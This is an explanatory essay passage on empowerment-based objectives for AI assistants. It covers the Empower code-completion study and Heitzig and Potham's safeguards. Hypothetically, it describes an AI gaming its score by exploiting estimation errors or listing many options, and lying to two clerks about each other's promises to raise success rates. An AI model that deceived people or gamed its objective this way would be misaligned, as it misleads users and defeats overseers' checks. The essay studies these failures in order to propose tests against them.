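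The results also show why acceptance rate is a poor measure of help. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted 53.7% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to 10 tokens and solved 15.6% of the problems. With the Empower version, it accepted only 31.7% of the suggestions but solved 28.2% of the problems.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. Each person worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each assistant. One assistant used Empower, with a much looser threshold of about 6%, and the other was the same model untrained and limited to 20 tokens:

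| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's main advantage was that it bothered them less. They had already worked on the same problem alone, so they probably knew what they wanted to type, which suits an assistant that finishes predictable text.

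The study didn't test what people knew, and its questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, but not whether anyone had discovered a function or a better approach. The method isn't designed to produce such discoveries. It stops where the person has a choice, and she then chooses among the options she already has in mind. If it were trained on the bookkeeper's habits, it might learn to fill in her next dozen figures but never suggest attaching the file. A developer could keep the stopping rule and add something at that point, such as two or three short alternatives, including one the person has not used.

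### Allowing for error

Every number in such an objective is an estimate, and an AI that pursues the highest score will tend to find the mistakes that raise it. Heitzig and Potham therefore have the AI choose each action with a probability proportional to 2 raised to the product of β*ᵣ* and its score, rather than always choosing the top-scoring action. If one action scores 1 bit higher than another, the AI picks it twice as often when β*ᵣ* is 1 and 32 times as often when β*ᵣ* is 5. A low β*ᵣ* limits the damage from a wrong score but also makes the AI ignore correct scores more often.

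They also suggest including in the world model a chance that the AI stops working, which should make it less inclined to leave people dependent on it. A skill the bookkeeper could use in another program would then count for more than one that needs this assistant.

Neither precaution helps much if the objective rewards the wrong thing. If the AI simply earns a point for each option it reveals, it can score highly by ending every reply with a list of 50. Rewarding lasting awareness removes most of that incentive, but the objective should also penalize the AI for taking up people's time. One of the evaluation scores used by Ellis and colleagues could serve as a model. A correct program starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 0.999 for every 10 tokens the person reads or every two they write. Reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 lowers it to 0.82. To test for spam, a developer could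 add 20 features that nobody needs, such as exporting totals in unusual fonts, and count how many the AI announces.

A human model that overestimates people is harder to notice, because it produces a high score. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. If the model assumes that everyone remembers whatever the AI mentions, one long message will seem to make people enormously powerful. Developers can test the model by having it predict how many people will use each option unprompted when they need it, then comparing its predictions with what real people do. The noisy model of the bookkeeper showed that matching people's average success rate isn't enough. The process that trains the human model also shouldn't reward higher power scores.

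The AI could also raise real success rates by deceiving people. Suppose two clerks will each update a shared ledger only if they expect the other to do the same. If the AI falsely tells each of them that the other has promised to, both will update it and get the accurate ledger they wanted. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might manipulate people's beliefs about one another in such cases. They suggest a penalty for any gap between those beliefs and the AI's own model of how people behave. This would discourage lies, but if the model were wrong, the penalty would encourage the AI to spread the error. Testers should therefore ask people afterwards what they believe about the options and about each other, check the answers against the facts, and count any gain in power that depends on a false belief as a failure.

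Finally, the objective can favour easy options over valuable ones. If every goal counts equally, teaching the bookkeeper ten new chart colours adds 1.8 bits to her power, while teaching her to find duplicate invoices adds only 0.32. Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could weight goals by how likely people are to have them. If each colour had a weight of 0.01 and the other options a weight of 1, all ten colours together would add less than 0.04 bits.

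Choosing the weights requires some of the guessing about goals that the approach was meant to avoid. The bookkeeper's past requests can't be the only source for them, because those requests leave out every option she hasn't found. A better source is people who have tried an option and can judge its value. To test for crowding out, a developer could have users try ten options that the AI chose to reveal and ten that it didn't, without telling them which were which, and record how much time each one saved. If the second ten save more, the AI is favoring options that are easy to learn over those people need.
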